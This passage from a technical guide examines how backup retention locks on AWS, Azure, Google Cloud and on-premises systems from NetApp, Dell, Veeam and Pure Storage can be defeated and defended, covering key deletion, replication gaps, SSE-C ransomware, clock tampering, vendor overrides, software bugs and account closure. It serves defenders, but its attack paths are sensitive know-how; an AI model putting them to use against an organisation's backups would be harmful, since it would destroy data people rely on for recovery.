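The longer fixed lock gives better protection after day 14 if the intruder can release holds. The event hold is better if the intruder cannot, because the 14 held copies then stay locked indefinitely. The event hold also helps when an ordinary fault stops backups, since a held copy's countdown starts only when someone releases it.

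Automatic release weakens this advantage. AWS offers a sample program that releases holds on noncurrent versions, and an owner can configure it to include versions hidden by a delete marker. An intruder could then start the countdown by adding a delete marker, without needing permission to release holds. The owner can avoid this by limiting the program to versions that a newer backup has replaced, although someone who can upload files could still replace a backup with rubbish. An alert on each release is therefore also worth having, and S3 can send one whenever someone releases a hold by an explicit request.

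Extending locks on a schedule, the older alternative to event holds, can also give the owner time to respond. AWS's *Maintaining object immutability by automatically extending Amazon S3 Object Lock retention periods* describes a weekly job that extends the lock on every current version before its remaining time falls below a chosen minimum. With a 90-day minimum and a 28-day extension cycle, the job sets each lock to expire 118 days ahead. If someone deletes a backup by name, the version becomes noncurrent and the extensions stop, but at least 90 days of protection remain. AWS estimates the cost at $7.63 a month for a million objects.

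Whichever lock the company uses, the owner can keep the surviving copies locked for longer by extending their retention dates. This takes minutes for 14 backup files but longer for a large bucket. When AWS tested its extension job on a billion objects, S3 Batch Operations took about eight hours to prepare and another 24 to apply the locks. The first inventory report can take up to 48 hours to arrive, so an owner who hasn't set one up could need more than three days. Owners should have inventory reports running beforehand and check that any policy limiting retention periods leaves room for an emergency extension.

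### Replicas that follow the original

A second copy in another region or account may give only limited protection against these problems if it is made with S3's replication feature, which AWS says copies an object's lock settings along with its data. The destination's default settings apply to objects uploaded there directly, not to replicas. A backup locked in governance mode at the source therefore has a governance-mode replica, even if the destination's default is compliance mode.

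When someone releases an event hold at the source, S3 also releases it at the destination, and the replica's countdown starts from the time of replication. With AWS's faster replication option, 99.99% of objects replicate within 15 minutes. In the 14-day example, the replicas would outlast the originals by only a few minutes. The replicas protect the company against losing a data centre, but one person with permission to release holds at the source can start the countdown on both copies.

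The owner of the destination can extend the replicas' retain-until dates, and the source cannot then shorten them, but this only helps if someone does it in time. It is safer to have a separate backup job write directly to a bucket in another account, with a fixed compliance-mode lock and credentials that nobody in the first account has. Releasing a hold at the source then does not affect the second copy.

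S3 doesn't apply lifecycle rules to an object whose replication is pending or has failed, so a rule can't remove the original before the copy exists.

An Azure customer can keep a second copy of a storage account in another region and switch to it if the first region fails, which Microsoft calls an unplanned failover. Updates reach the second region after a delay, and Microsoft warns that policy changes made since the last synchronisation don't reach it. If an administrator locked a policy or extended its retention period shortly before the failure, the second region may still have the unlocked policy or the shorter period.

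A policy locked and synchronised long before the failover stays locked, so the gap mainly affects recent changes. Microsoft's remedy is to make those changes again after the failover. Until someone does, an administrator could remove a policy that the company believes is permanent, so checking the locks should be one of the first steps in the recovery plan.

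## Locked data that can no longer be read

Restoring an encrypted backup requires both the stored data and the encryption key, but a retention lock protects only the data. A customer-managed key is kept in a separate service with its own permissions and deletion rules.

### One key for a whole archive

Cloud storage services use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default*, S3 generates a unique data key for each uploaded object, encrypts the content with it, and then encrypts the data key with a root key. To read the object, S3 has to decrypt the data key before it can decrypt the content.

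AWS owns the root key by default. Customers can instead use a customer-managed key, which they control through AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). Call this key *K*, and let *m* be an object's content and *k* its data key. If *E*(*a*, *b*) means *b* encrypted with *a*, S3 stores

*E*(*k*, *m*) and *E*(*K*, *k*)

Each of a million objects has its own *k*, but they can all depend on the same *K*. Object Lock protects the two stored items but not *K*, which is why AWS warns about lost keys. If someone deletes *K*, nobody can recover the data keys, and the whole archive becomes unreadable. Every lock stays in force, and the owner has to keep paying to store the archive.

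### Deleting a key on AWS

AWS deletes a KMS key after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The person who requests the deletion sets the period, which defaults to 30 days. The key stops working as soon as the wait begins.

Suppose an intruder schedules the deletion of a backup key on 1 March with the minimum waiting period of seven days. From that day, KMS refuses to decrypt anything with the key, so restores fail. An administrator can cancel the deletion without losing any data until the waiting period ends, on 8 March or up to 24 hours later. AWS then permanently deletes the key. If the backups have a one-year lock, S3 will protect the unreadable data for most of another year.

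The owner may not notice in time that a key has stopped working. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes a virtual server with an encrypted disk. The server's hardware holds a decrypted copy of the disk's data key while the disk is attached, so the server keeps running after its KMS key stops working. If someone detaches the disk, though, they can't attach it again. A company's systems can therefore seem to work normally while the key they share with their backups is days from deletion. If the key is already gone, a running server may hold the last readable copy of the data, and the owner should copy its files elsewhere before restarting it.

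AWS suggests an alarm that goes off when a person or program tries to use a key that is waiting to be deleted. This works well for a key that a nightly backup job uses, because the next job will trigger the alarm. It does little to protect an archive that nobody reads, since a week can easily pass without anyone trying to use the key. CloudTrail also logs the deletion request, and an alert on that entry can reach the owner on the first day.

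A customer can make the wait longer by creating a key with replicas in other regions. The primary key's waiting period starts only after all the replicas have been deleted. The replicas and the primary key each have a waiting period of at least seven days, so the owner has at least 14 days to step in.

Some customers generate their own key material and import it into KMS. Deleting the imported material makes the key unusable until the owner imports it again, so the NCSC's advice to keep a paper copy in a safe works well. The paper copy doesn't help if someone deletes the KMS key itself, because AWS ties data encrypted with a symmetric key, the kind S3 uses, to that particular KMS key. A new KMS key with identical material can't decrypt the data.

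Disabling a key also blocks restores, with no waiting period, but an administrator can re-enable the key. AWS Backup has a similar problem that doesn't involve keys. It stores a backup of a virtual server as a machine image, a template for starting new servers. If someone disables the image, the backup still exists but can't be restored until someone enables the image again. Regular test restores would catch either problem.

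### How Google Cloud and Azure treat the key

Google Cloud's key service, Cloud KMS, stores key material in numbered key versions. If a version encrypts an object that is under a locked retention policy or has its own locked retention setting, Google won't destroy that version until the object's retention period has ended and no holds remain on it. After that, an administrator can destroy the version even if the object still exists. An unlocked policy doesn't give the key this protection.

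Google's documentation sets no such condition for disabling a key version. While the version is disabled, nobody can download or copy the objects that depend on it. Removing the storage service's permission to use the key has the same effect. An administrator can reverse either change, so an intruder could delay a restore this way but couldn't destroy the backup.

An outage of this kind is easy to miss because Google encrypts object names and most other metadata with its own keys, so listing the bucket still works. A monitoring program that only checks whether last night's backup is there will find nothing wrong, so it also needs to read some of the data.

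For keys that don't protect locked objects, Google relies on a delay before destruction, as AWS does. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives a default of 30 days. The owner can choose another period when creating the key, and an organisation can enforce a minimum across all its keys. Because the delay is set when the key is created, someone who later asks to destroy the key can't choose a shorter one.

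Microsoft's overview of immutable storage doesn't mention encryption keys, and Azure's protection comes from the key service instead. According to Microsoft's *Customer-managed keys for Azure Storage encryption*, the customer's key encrypts the root key of an entire storage account. If someone disables the customer's key, reads and writes fail with a 403 error for every user. The problem is easier to spot because new backups fail as well as restores.

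Azure requires two safeguards on any key vault that holds such a key. Soft delete keeps a deleted key recoverable for 7 to 90 days (90 by default). The owner chooses the period when creating the vault and can't change it later. Purge protection stops anyone from permanently deleting the key before the period ends, and Microsoft says even its own staff can't override this. When the period ends, the vault purges the key automatically. Microsoft documents no exception for keys that protect locked blobs.

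| Provider | Does a lock on the data stop someone destroying the key? | Time to reverse a key deletion | Who sets that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | No | 7 to 30 days | The person requesting the deletion |
| Google Cloud | Yes, until the lock ends | 30 days by default, where deletion is allowed | The key's creator, above any minimum set by the organisation |
| Azure | No documented block | 7 to 90 days | The vault's creator |

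Google's rule is the strongest of the three for long retention periods. Ninety days is plenty of time for a company that monitors its keys, but it is a small part of a five-year lock.

### Keeping the key out of reach

The simplest defence is to use the provider's own keys. AWS customers can't delete keys that AWS owns or manages, and S3 uses AWS's keys unless someone chooses otherwise. But customers can't disable these keys to cut off access to stolen data, and some compliance frameworks require a key management service. For a locked backup with no such requirement, the provider's keys are the better choice, because the owner's main concern is being able to restore it.

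A company that needs its own key can keep it in a different account from the backups, under different administrators, so that an intruder who controls the storage account can't delete the key. Azure lets customers put the key vault in a separate subscription or a separate tenant, which has its own directory of users. The company then has to protect both accounts, because the archive depends on both.

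AWS added another defence in April 2026, when KMS began recording the time of each key's last use. A key's policy can now block anyone from deleting or disabling the key if it was used too recently. AWS's example policy blocks both actions for any key used in the past 365 days.

This suits a busy key better than an archive key. If nobody has read or added to an archive for more than a year, the policy in AWS's example no longer protects the key, although the company may still need it to recover from a disaster. AWS warns that a key's last use doesn't show whether someone will need it in future. A quarterly restore test would keep the key protected, but a yearly test comes too close to the limit. The owner could also write a policy that denies deletion regardless of use. In either case, the people and programs that run the backups shouldn't have permission to edit the policy.

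Administrators also can't use KMS to find out how much data depends on a key, because it keeps no record of what it has encrypted. AWS recommends disabling a key before deleting it and watching for failures. For an archive, seeing no failures proves little unless the owner tries to restore data while the key is disabled.

### Ransomware that used the customer's own encryption option

An intruder can also make data unreadable by re-encrypting it with a different key. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, reported in *Abusing AWS Native Services* (January 2025) that a ransomware group it called Codefinger had attacked two organisations this way.

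Codefinger used stolen AWS credentials and an S3 option called server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C), in which the customer sends a key with each request and S3 uses it without storing it. The group overwrote its victims' data with copies encrypted under a key that only the group held, and demanded payment for the key. It also set lifecycle rules to delete the files within seven days.

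AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* also reported a rise in such overwriting and stressed that the attackers had valid credentials and hadn't exploited a flaw in S3. AWS introduced automatic countermeasures that it said stopped a high percentage of attempts, but it acknowledged that it could not reliably tell malicious requests from legitimate ones.

Halcyon said there was no known way to recover the data without paying, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) noted that victims could restore their data if they had versioning on. An intruder with enough permissions could also delete the older versions, unless a compliance-mode lock protected them.

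In April 2026, AWS turned SSE-C off by default for new uploads. The change covers new buckets in almost every region, and existing buckets in accounts that had no SSE-C objects in any bucket. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* says most customers no longer use the option because it lacks flexibility, and doesn't mention ransomware. But AWS had recommended blocking SSE-C in its response to the attacks a year earlier, so the attacks are very likely part of the reason.

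Anyone with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can turn SSE-C back on. A resource control policy that rejects SSE-C requests across the organisation is harder to undo. Companies with older SSE-C data need to check their existing buckets themselves.

### Changing the key on a stored object

In January 2026, AWS added a function to S3 that replaces an object's encryption key without moving the data, whatever the object's size or storage class (*Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects*, 2026). A single batch job can cover up to 20 billion objects.

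The function helps companies that must adopt customer-managed keys, but it also weakens versioning as a defence. When Codefinger overwrote objects in versioned buckets, the originals remained as older versions. The new function changes the key of an existing version, including an older one if the request names it, so no copy remains under the old key.

Locked data is safe from this. AWS's *Update object encryption* says the function fails on any object with a retention period or a legal hold. In governance mode, or with a legal hold, someone with the right permission has to remove the lock first. In compliance mode, nobody can use the function on the object. For unlocked data, the function accepts only KMS keys, and by default they must belong to the bucket owner's account. If an intruder switches the data to such a key and then schedules the key's deletion, the owner can still cancel the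 deletion during the waiting period.

The refusal means an owner must choose the key carefully before locking anything. If a company locks ten years of records under a key that it later wants to retire, it has to keep that key until the last lock ends. Azure is more flexible because a customer can switch an account between the customer's own key and Microsoft's at any time. When the customer switches, Azure re-encrypts only the root key and leaves the data as it is. The ability to switch keys deserves the same protection as the key.

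### Destroying a key to erase data

Some organisations destroy encryption keys on purpose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people, in certain circumstances, require an organisation to erase their personal data. A company can't delete one customer's record from a compliance-mode archive before the record's retention period ends, but it may be able to destroy the key that decrypts it. Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources* calls this crypto-shredding and describes it as a way to make data permanently unrecoverable.

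The company has to give each person's records a separate key before it locks the data, since S3 won't change the key on a compliance-mode object later. If one key covers the whole archive, destroying it to erase one person's records would make everyone else's unreadable too.

The GDPR doesn't define erasure, so whether destroying an encryption key is enough is open to dispute. The argument in favour is that the regulation covers only information that someone could reasonably link to a person, and nobody can learn anything from encrypted data without its key. The argument against is that the data still exists, and stays secret only if no copy of the key survives and nobody ever breaks the encryption.

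Copies of a key can outlast its deletion. Google says key material can remain in its systems for up to 45 days after the scheduled destruction. When a KMS key is stored in CloudHSM, AWS's dedicated key-storage hardware, deleting the key doesn't remove its material from the hardware's backups, so the customer has to delete those too. A company that imported its own key also has to destroy the original, including any paper copy. For long locks, the encryption itself is a greater worry, because nobody can promise that today's methods will hold for many decades. Key destruction is therefore easier to defend as erasure when the lock has only a few years left and the company can account for every copy of the key.

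Destroying the key can also breach a duty to keep the data. Google Cloud warns of this in its guidance on key destruction. It also refuses to destroy Cloud KMS keys for locked objects until the retention period ends, so customers cannot use them for crypto-shredding before then. AWS leaves customers to decide whether to destroy a key and to bear the legal risk.

The GDPR avoids some of these conflicts by making an exception where EU or national law requires an organisation to keep the data. A European company with such a duty can generally refuse an erasure request until the duty ends. The exception doesn't cover retention duties under American law, so a firm subject to both may have to keep a record under American law that the GDPR requires it to erase.

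Ordinary backups cause fewer problems if their locks are short. A company can erase a person's record from its live systems at once and let the locked copies expire within, say, 30 days. The GDPR requires erasure without undue delay, and a month is much easier to justify than ten years. The company also needs a list of erased records so that it can remove them again if it restores a backup that still contains them.

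## Root access, clocks and vendor support on storage systems

A company that keeps locked backups on its own storage system has access to parts of the machine that a cloud customer does not. Its staff administer the operating system and can unplug the disks. Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its operating system remotely. If the storage software runs in a virtual machine, whoever administers the physical host can delete the virtual machine and its disks.

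Root access, clocks and vendor support all operate beneath the software that enforces the lock, so a lock on the customer's own hardware is fundamentally weaker than one that a provider runs. A thief with the root user's password for an AWS account can only send requests, which S3 can refuse, but one who controls the storage system's host or operating system may be able to destroy the data without sending the storage software a request.

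### NetApp's trusted and untrusted administrators

SnapLock, the WORM feature of NetApp's ONTAP storage operating system, has two modes. According to Walter and Tulledge (2023) in *Compliant WORM storage using NetApp SnapLock*, SnapLock Enterprise is for companies that trust their storage administrators, and SnapLock Compliance is for companies that don't or, because of regulation, can't.

In ONTAP's Enterprise mode, even an administrator can't alter a locked file, but one with root privileges can destroy the volume that holds it before the retention period ends. A user with a special compliance role can also use privileged delete to delete single files early. ONTAP records who deleted each file and when in a log that nobody can erase. The owner can permanently disable privileged delete, but an administrator with root privileges can still destroy the volume.

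In compliance mode, nobody can use privileged delete, reinitialise the disks or destroy a volume during the retention period, according to NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP SnapLock*. Since ONTAP 9.13.1, owners of either kind of volume can require several administrators to approve changes to settings such as retention periods and privileged delete. Unless this option is turned on, one administrator can make the changes alone.

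NetApp also warns that if a company using Enterprise mode lets ONTAP move rarely used data to cloud storage, SnapLock no longer protects that data, because a cloud administrator can delete it. Before a customer can use SnapLock with this feature, NetApp's account team has to file a request recording that the customer understands this risk.

NetApp's product range also suggests how much depends on the hardware. ONTAP Select is a version of ONTAP that customers run as a virtual machine on their own servers. It includes SnapLock Enterprise but not SnapLock Compliance, according to NetApp's *ONTAP Select support for ONTAP features*. AWS's *Amazon FSx for NetApp ONTAP supports write once, read many (WORM) protection* (2023) announced that customers can use both modes on Amazon's hosted version of ONTAP, where AWS runs the hardware.

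NetApp doesn't give a reason for the omission, but its test simulator, which also runs as a virtual machine, shows the problem. Walter and Tulledge recommend the simulator for trying out Compliance mode because the tester can delete the whole machine afterwards, including the locked files. In production, the same deletion would destroy records that the lock is meant to protect.

Dell's *Compliance Data Requirements* says the virtual edition of its backup storage has matched the compliance protection of its physical systems since software version 7.12, provided the customer follows Dell's hardening practices. A company that relies on this protection should have different administrators manage the virtual machine host and the backups.

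### Dell's security officer

The Retention Lock feature on Dell's Data Domain backup storage systems has a governance mode and a compliance mode. In governance mode, an administrator can lift the lock on a file or a whole directory. Dell's *Data Domain*, a support article revised in June 2026, shows the system asking for an administrator's password as confirmation, which doesn't stop an intruder who has stolen that password.

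In compliance mode, nobody can lift a lock early. The system also refuses commands that would destroy the file system or delete a storage area that still contains files. Some other commands need approval from a security officer, a second user with a separate login. Once compliance mode is on, the administrator can't switch this requirement off.

The arrangement depends on two different people holding the two logins. According to Dell's *Security Officer Sign-On requirements*, the administrator creates the first security officer, who can then add or remove others. If the administrator chooses the officer's password and keeps a copy, one person has both logins. The officer should set a new password straight away and store it where the administrator can't reach it. Any one officer can approve a command, so appointing several makes it easier to find one at night but gives an intruder more people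 to target.

Physical access is harder to deal with. Dell's support staff can't start a compliance-mode system in single-user mode, a recovery mode with low-level control of the machine, unless someone is on site with a USB drive. Reinstalling the system from a USB drive erases all its data, including locked files. An employee with a key to the server room can do this, though a remote intruder can't. The remedy is to control who enters the room and keep another copy elsewhere.

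Someone with access to the management controller could avoid the need for a visit, so Dell blocks administrators from adding new users to it in compliance mode. Existing users keep their access, so their passwords need as much protection as the security officer's.

Dell's PowerScale file storage has a compliance mode that removes the root account. Administrators instead work through an account that can run only approved commands.

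### A hardened Linux server

Companies can also build a locked backup store from an ordinary Linux server. Linux lets the root user mark a file as immutable, which stops anyone from changing or deleting it until root removes the mark. Veeam's backup software offers a "hardened repository" that works this way.

Veeam's *How Immutability Works* describes a service without root privileges that communicates with the backup server over the network, and a second service with root privileges that checks the files every 20 minutes and adds or removes the immutable mark. An intruder who takes over the network service therefore can't unlock the backups.

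The backup server also holds no password that an intruder could use to log in to the repository. According to Veeam's *Hardened Repository*, an administrator enters the login once, during installation, and Veeam doesn't store it. Repositories built on Veeam's own appliance can use certificates instead. Keeping the password off the backup server is a strong defence against ransomware that has spread through the rest of the company, since that server is an obvious target.

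The mark that makes backup files immutable doesn't restrict someone with root access to the repository, who can remove it from every file at once without waiting or asking anyone. The owner therefore has to keep remote root logins off and protect the management controller, which could otherwise be used to wipe the disks. Veeam's newer appliance requires a second person, a security officer, to approve privileged actions such as root access, according to Working Hard In IT's *Why You Need an Immutable Backup Repository*, a blog article about a test version. The article warns that an administrator who needs root access to fix a fault can't wait until the next working day, so the company needs an officer who is always reachable.

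### Asking the vendor for an override

Pure Storage, which changed its name to Everpure in February 2026, uses its own support department as part of the lock. Its storage systems delete data in two steps. An administrator first "destroys" a volume or a snapshot (a saved copy of a volume at one moment), which leaves it recoverable for 24 hours by default. "Eradicating" it then removes it permanently, and an administrator can normally do this without waiting.

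Pure Storage's SafeMode feature prevents anyone at the customer's company from eradicating anything until a timer runs out. *Ransomware Remediation with FlashArray SafeMode* says most customers set the timer to 14 days, and the maximum is 30. Pure Storage suggests seven days as a rule of thumb in its advice to hospitals.

SafeMode's timer starts when someone destroys the data, so it has the same weakness as soft delete. *From Disaster to Recovery* describes a case in which business applications were deleted on one of these systems and the delay left little time to recover them. It warns that next time the timer might expire before the data is recovered.

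To empty the system early, for example to free space after a migration, two authorised contacts must join a conference call with support and give their six-digit PINs. The customer names between two and five contacts, and Pure Storage gives each a PIN. Pure Storage's descriptions mention no waiting period after the call, so callers who pass this check could have the data erased at once.

An override of this kind is only as secure as the vendor's method of telling a real customer from an impostor. An intruder who has been reading the company's email may know the contacts' names, the system's serial number and the details of past support tickets, so knowing these proves little. The PINs are better evidence, because two six-digit PINs have a trillion possible combinations, making them impractical to guess if support limits the attempts. But if both contacts keep their PINs in the same shared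 password store, an intruder who breaks into it gets both.

Pure Storage advises customers to consider naming contacts from outside the storage team, such as a compliance officer, and to tell support immediately when a contact changes jobs or leaves. The contacts should keep their PINs off the company's network. A vendor could add protection by calling contacts back on numbers recorded in advance and by delaying the deletion for a day or two while it alerts everyone on the list.

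Pure Storage later introduced a way to approve changes without the call. Its *What is Enhanced SafeMode Management in Pure1?* describes how a customer gives at least two people an approver role in Pure1, the company's management website. Each registers a mobile phone number for an additional identity check. This is quicker, and no support engineer has to judge whether a voice is genuine, but the protection now depends on the approvers' accounts and phones. An intruder who could reassign the approver role or change the registered numbers might not need to deceive anyone, so the customer should restrict those changes and set up alerts for them.

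Both methods prevent ordinary automation from making the final decision. Scripts that try to eradicate data get an error, and Pure Storage's *about_Pfa2SafeMode* says its automation tools can't switch SafeMode on or off for a whole system. Some evidence suggests that this separation works during an attack. SiliconANGLE's *Everpure pitches storage as the last line of cyber defense* (2026) reports Everpure's account of intruders who used stolen credentials to delete thousands of computers and virtual clusters at a large American company but could not affect its SafeMode snapshots. Everpure said the customer restored its most important operations within hours, but it didn't name the customer and was promoting the product at the time.

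AWS offers no override for a compliance-mode vault once its grace time has ended, and according to its support guidance, even AWS Support can't remove the lock. If so, an intruder couldn't get the lock removed by impersonating the customer to AWS Support. Customers can't inspect AWS's systems to confirm this, but a promise that nobody can remove the lock is easier to audit than one that depends on how a support engineer handles a call.

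Dell makes a similar promise for Data Domain's compliance mode. If locked files fill the system, neither the administrator nor Dell's support staff can remove them early to free space. The owner has to add disks, wait for the locks to expire, or reinstall the system and lose everything on it.

| System | Administrator alone | With a second person | With the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapLock Enterprise | Can destroy volumes; a user with the compliance role can delete single files | Optional approval for settings such as privileged delete | Not needed for early deletion |
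| SnapLock Compliance | Can extend locks but not shorten them | Optional approval for changes to retention settings | No override documented |
| Data Domain, governance mode | Can lift locks | Not needed | Not needed |
| Data Domain, compliance mode | Can extend locks but not lift them | Security officer approves clock changes and some other commands | Support can't lift locks |
| Hardened Linux repository | Can remove locks with root access | Security officer approves root access on Veeam's newer appliance | Not needed |
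| SafeMode | Can destroy data but not eradicate it before the timer ends | Two approvers can change settings through Pure1 | Under the older method, support joins a call with two contacts |

### Moving the clock forward

If retention locks depend on an ordinary system clock, an administrator can end every lock with less than a year to run by setting the clock forward a year. Cloud customers can't change the provider's clocks, but someone has to set the clock on a company's own server.

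NetApp's answer is a separate ComplianceClock, which the administrator sets once. After that it counts ticks from the hardware and takes no notice of changes to the system's date. Each SnapLock volume also stores its own time. If *V* is the volume's stored time, *S*₀ the system's ComplianceClock at the last update and *S*₁ its value now, the volume's new time is

*V* + (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

ONTAP does this calculation only if the volume is still on the same system with the same clock. If someone moves the disks to another machine, ONTAP adds nothing for the time since the last update, so a clock that is a year ahead on the new machine doesn't add that year.

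The ComplianceClock stops when the power is off, so a system that is off for ten days will release its locked files ten days late. NetApp's *Why is there a time difference between system clock and SnapLock Compliance* says that the clock is designed to favor tamper resistance over accuracy.

An administrator may still need to correct a clock that was wrong from the start. NetApp's *Initialize the Compliance Clock* explains that ONTAP has allowed a reset since version 9.14.1, but only if the system has no SnapLock volumes or volumes with snapshot locking on. A reset therefore cannot shorten an existing lock. The clock initially copies the system's date, so the administrator should check the date and time zone before starting it.

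On virtual versions of ONTAP, an administrator can have the ComplianceClock corrected over the network whenever it is off by more than 24 hours. ONTAP accepts the system's time only if it agrees with the company's time servers. This prevents locks from ending late, but makes them depend on those servers. NetApp asks the administrator to confirm that the servers are trustworthy and the connection is secure. A company that can't be sure of both should leave the option off and accept that some locks will end late.

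In compliance mode, Dell's Data Domain requires a security officer to approve any command that could change the system clock. The software also regularly checks the clock against times it has saved and adds up any differences of more than 15 minutes. If they total more than two weeks in a year, the file system shuts down until a security officer restarts it. The shutdown interrupts backups and restores, but the locked files are still there when the system comes back.

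Owners can also limit how far and how often anyone may change the date, according to Dell's *Data security settings*. In its setup instructions, Dell tells administrators to leave these limits off by default.

A two-week error is small for a record with a seven-year lock, but it is the full length of a 14-day backup lock, so the shutdown alone may come too late to protect short-lived backups. The officer's approval matters more for these backups, and a longer lock leaves more margin.

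Veeam's repository checks the clock every ten minutes. If *U*₀ and *U*₁ are two successive readings of the system's time and *I* is the interval that should separate them, the shift is

(*U*₁ − *U*₀) − *I*

Normally both parts are 600 seconds and the shift is zero. If someone moves the clock forward by 30 days, the shift is 30 days. Veeam also compares the system's time with the server's hardware clock. If either check finds a shift of more than 24 hours, Veeam stops removing locks, so the backups stay protected even if an intruder has taken over the company's time server.

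But Veeam also stops adding locks, so new backups stay unprotected until someone resets the check. Switching the repository off for more than a day has the same effect. Veeam puts a warning in the backup job's report, and the owner should treat it as urgent. The administrator should find out why the time changed before resetting the check, which requires root access or the repository's own management console.

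### Faults in the lock software

A programming error can defeat even a well-designed lock. In January 2026, NetApp disclosed in *CVE-2026-22050 Locked Snapshot Vulnerability in ONTAP 9* (2026) that a privileged remote attacker could remove the expiry time from a locked snapshot. The attacker could then delete the snapshot, or the volume containing it, before the retention period ended. The fault affected systems with snapshot locking enabled. NetApp had introduced this feature, which is separate from SnapLock's two modes, to stop rogue administrators from deleting snapshots. NetApp fixed the fault in ONTAP 9.16.1P9 and 9.17.1P2 but offered no workaround, so affected customers have to install an update.

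S3-compatible storage systems have had similar faults. They accept the same requests as Amazon S3, so a backup program can use Object Lock on them without modification. But each vendor writes its own code to enforce the lock, so some systems may carry out a request that S3 would refuse.

Bodley (2021) reported in *s3 object lock* on 3 August that Ceph, open-source storage software that companies run on their own servers, let users change an object's lock from compliance mode to governance mode. Users with the bypass permission could then delete data that nobody should have been able to delete. Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Ceph, released a fix on 30 August in ceph-16.2.0-112.el8cp (advisory RHBA-2021:3294).

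Benjamin (2022), in *rgw*, reported a second fault that let users delete locked object versions without a change of mode, because some parts of Ceph's code lost track of which version a request referred to. Red Hat released a fix in January 2023, nearly six months after the report.

Another fault affected extremely long locks. Ceph stored retain-until dates as a count of seconds since the start of 1970, in a field with room for only 2³² values. The count runs out in February 2106, and Benjamin (2023), in *rgw*, explains that Ceph cut off the part of any later date that didn't fit. For a date up to 136 years past that point, if *T* is the correct count, Ceph stored

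*T* − 2³²

A lock meant to last until 1 January 2126 would be stored with a date in November 1989, so it would never protect anything. The bug did not affect default retention periods set in days. Red Hat's fix in December 2023 stores new dates correctly but can't repair dates already stored, so owners who chose dates after 2106 need to check each object's retain-until date and reset it if it is wrong.

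Updates and tests are the main defences against faults like these. After each upgrade, the owner can put a one-day compliance lock on a worthless file and check that the system blocks attempts to delete the file, shorten the lock or change the lock's mode. A second copy on a different vendor's system also helps, because the same programming error is unlikely to affect both.

Some S3-compatible systems don't offer compliance mode, the stricter retention mode. VAST Data's *Managing Object Locking via S3 Client Requests* says the mode is not supported, so every lock with a retention period is in governance mode. A company that needs protection from its own administrators should keep another copy of its data on a system with compliance mode.

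Dell's ECS supports both governance and compliance modes, but its policies can't control which one a user sets as a bucket's default, so a company can't use them to require compliance mode as the default. Dell says ECS inherits this limitation from AWS's design. It suggests blocking direct changes to bucket defaults and having users make them through a company portal that checks the mode first. Alternatively, a load balancer, which passes requests on to the storage servers, can reject requests that set the wrong mode. It has to decrypt the traffic to inspect it, so the company then has another machine to protect.

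## Closed accounts and unpaid bills

A cloud retention lock lasts only as long as the account that contains it. AWS acknowledges this exception to S3's compliance mode, and it also applies to AWS Backup's Vault Lock. When a customer closes an account that contains a locked vault, AWS suspends the account for 90 days and keeps the backups. If nobody reopens the account in that time, AWS deletes the backups despite the lock.

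AWS calls these 90 days the post-closure period. If someone closes an account at time *c*, AWS deletes a locked version early only if its retain-until date *R* satisfies

*R* > *c* + 90 days

A record with six years left on its lock would lose almost all of that protection. A 14-day lock on a backup would expire long before the 90 days ended. But nobody can read either one until someone reopens the account, and delaying a restore may be all an intruder needs to do.

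### Who can close an AWS account

Companies with several AWS accounts usually group them in AWS Organizations. Each organisation has one management account, which sets policies for the other accounts and pays their bills. The others are member accounts. An account outside any organisation is a standalone account.

According to AWS, only the root user can close a standalone account, and has to do so by signing in to the AWS website and typing in the account ID. AWS offers no API for this, so a script can't do it with a stolen access key. A program that operates a web browser could fill in the form, but it would need the root user's password and any second login factor, which the owner should keep away from automated systems. AWS Support won't close an account on request either, according to AWS's *Why do I get an error*, so an attacker can't get one closed by impersonating its owner to Support.

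AWS gives the same steps in its guide for the European Sovereign Cloud, its separate cloud for European customers, but leaves out the instruction to sign in as root. Customers there should check which of their users can close an account.

Member accounts are much easier to close. Anyone in the management account with the right permission can close one on the website or by sending a `CloseAccount` request. AWS's *Close an account created in Account Factory* confirms that this doesn't require the member account's root credentials. An administrator in the management account can therefore close a member account even if the company keeps those credentials in a safe.

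One request can also close two accounts. Some companies have an account in AWS GovCloud (US), a separate set of regions for sensitive American workloads, and AWS links each of these to a standard account. According to AWS's *CloseAccount*, closing the standard account through the API also closes the GovCloud account. A company that keeps its second copy in the linked account could lose access to both copies at once.

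The root user of the management account can close it only after every member account has been closed or removed. According to AWS's *Closing a management account in your organization*, AWS deletes the organisation and its policies when the management account's post-closure period ends.

### An organisation of 40 accounts

AWS limits how many member accounts an organisation can close in any 30 days. The limit used to be 10% of the members, but never less than ten accounts. AWS's *Document history for the Account Management User Guide* records a correction to 20% and 250 accounts on 23 June 2026, though the older figures still appear in some of AWS's guidance. For an organisation with *n* member accounts, the limit in AWS's list of quotas is now

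min(1,000, max(250, *n*/5))

A company might have a management account and 39 member accounts, three of which hold its backups. Under the old limit, an intruder in the management account could close ten member accounts in a month, and could choose to include all three backup accounts. Under the current limit of 250, the intruder can close all 39.

AWS processes three closures at a time, and each takes a few minutes. At five minutes each, the three backup accounts would close in the first five minutes and all 39 in a little over an hour. The monthly limit slows an intruder down only in a very large organisation. AWS once gave the example of a company with 500 member accounts, which could close 50 of them a month at the time and can now close 250.

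### Ninety days to reopen the account

The owner can undo a closure, but has to notice it first. AWS emails a confirmation to the root user's address, and the organisation's list of accounts shows a "CLOSED" label for up to 90 days. Requests from other accounts to the closed one should also start to fail, so a nightly job that writes backups there will report an error the next time it runs. If nobody writes to or reads an archive, there will be no such errors to notice.

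Closing a different account can also make locked backups unreadable, if that account holds their encryption keys. Requests to use the keys should then fail, like any other request from outside that account, and AWS deletes the keys after 90 days. The account that holds the keys therefore needs the same protection against closure as the account that holds the backups.

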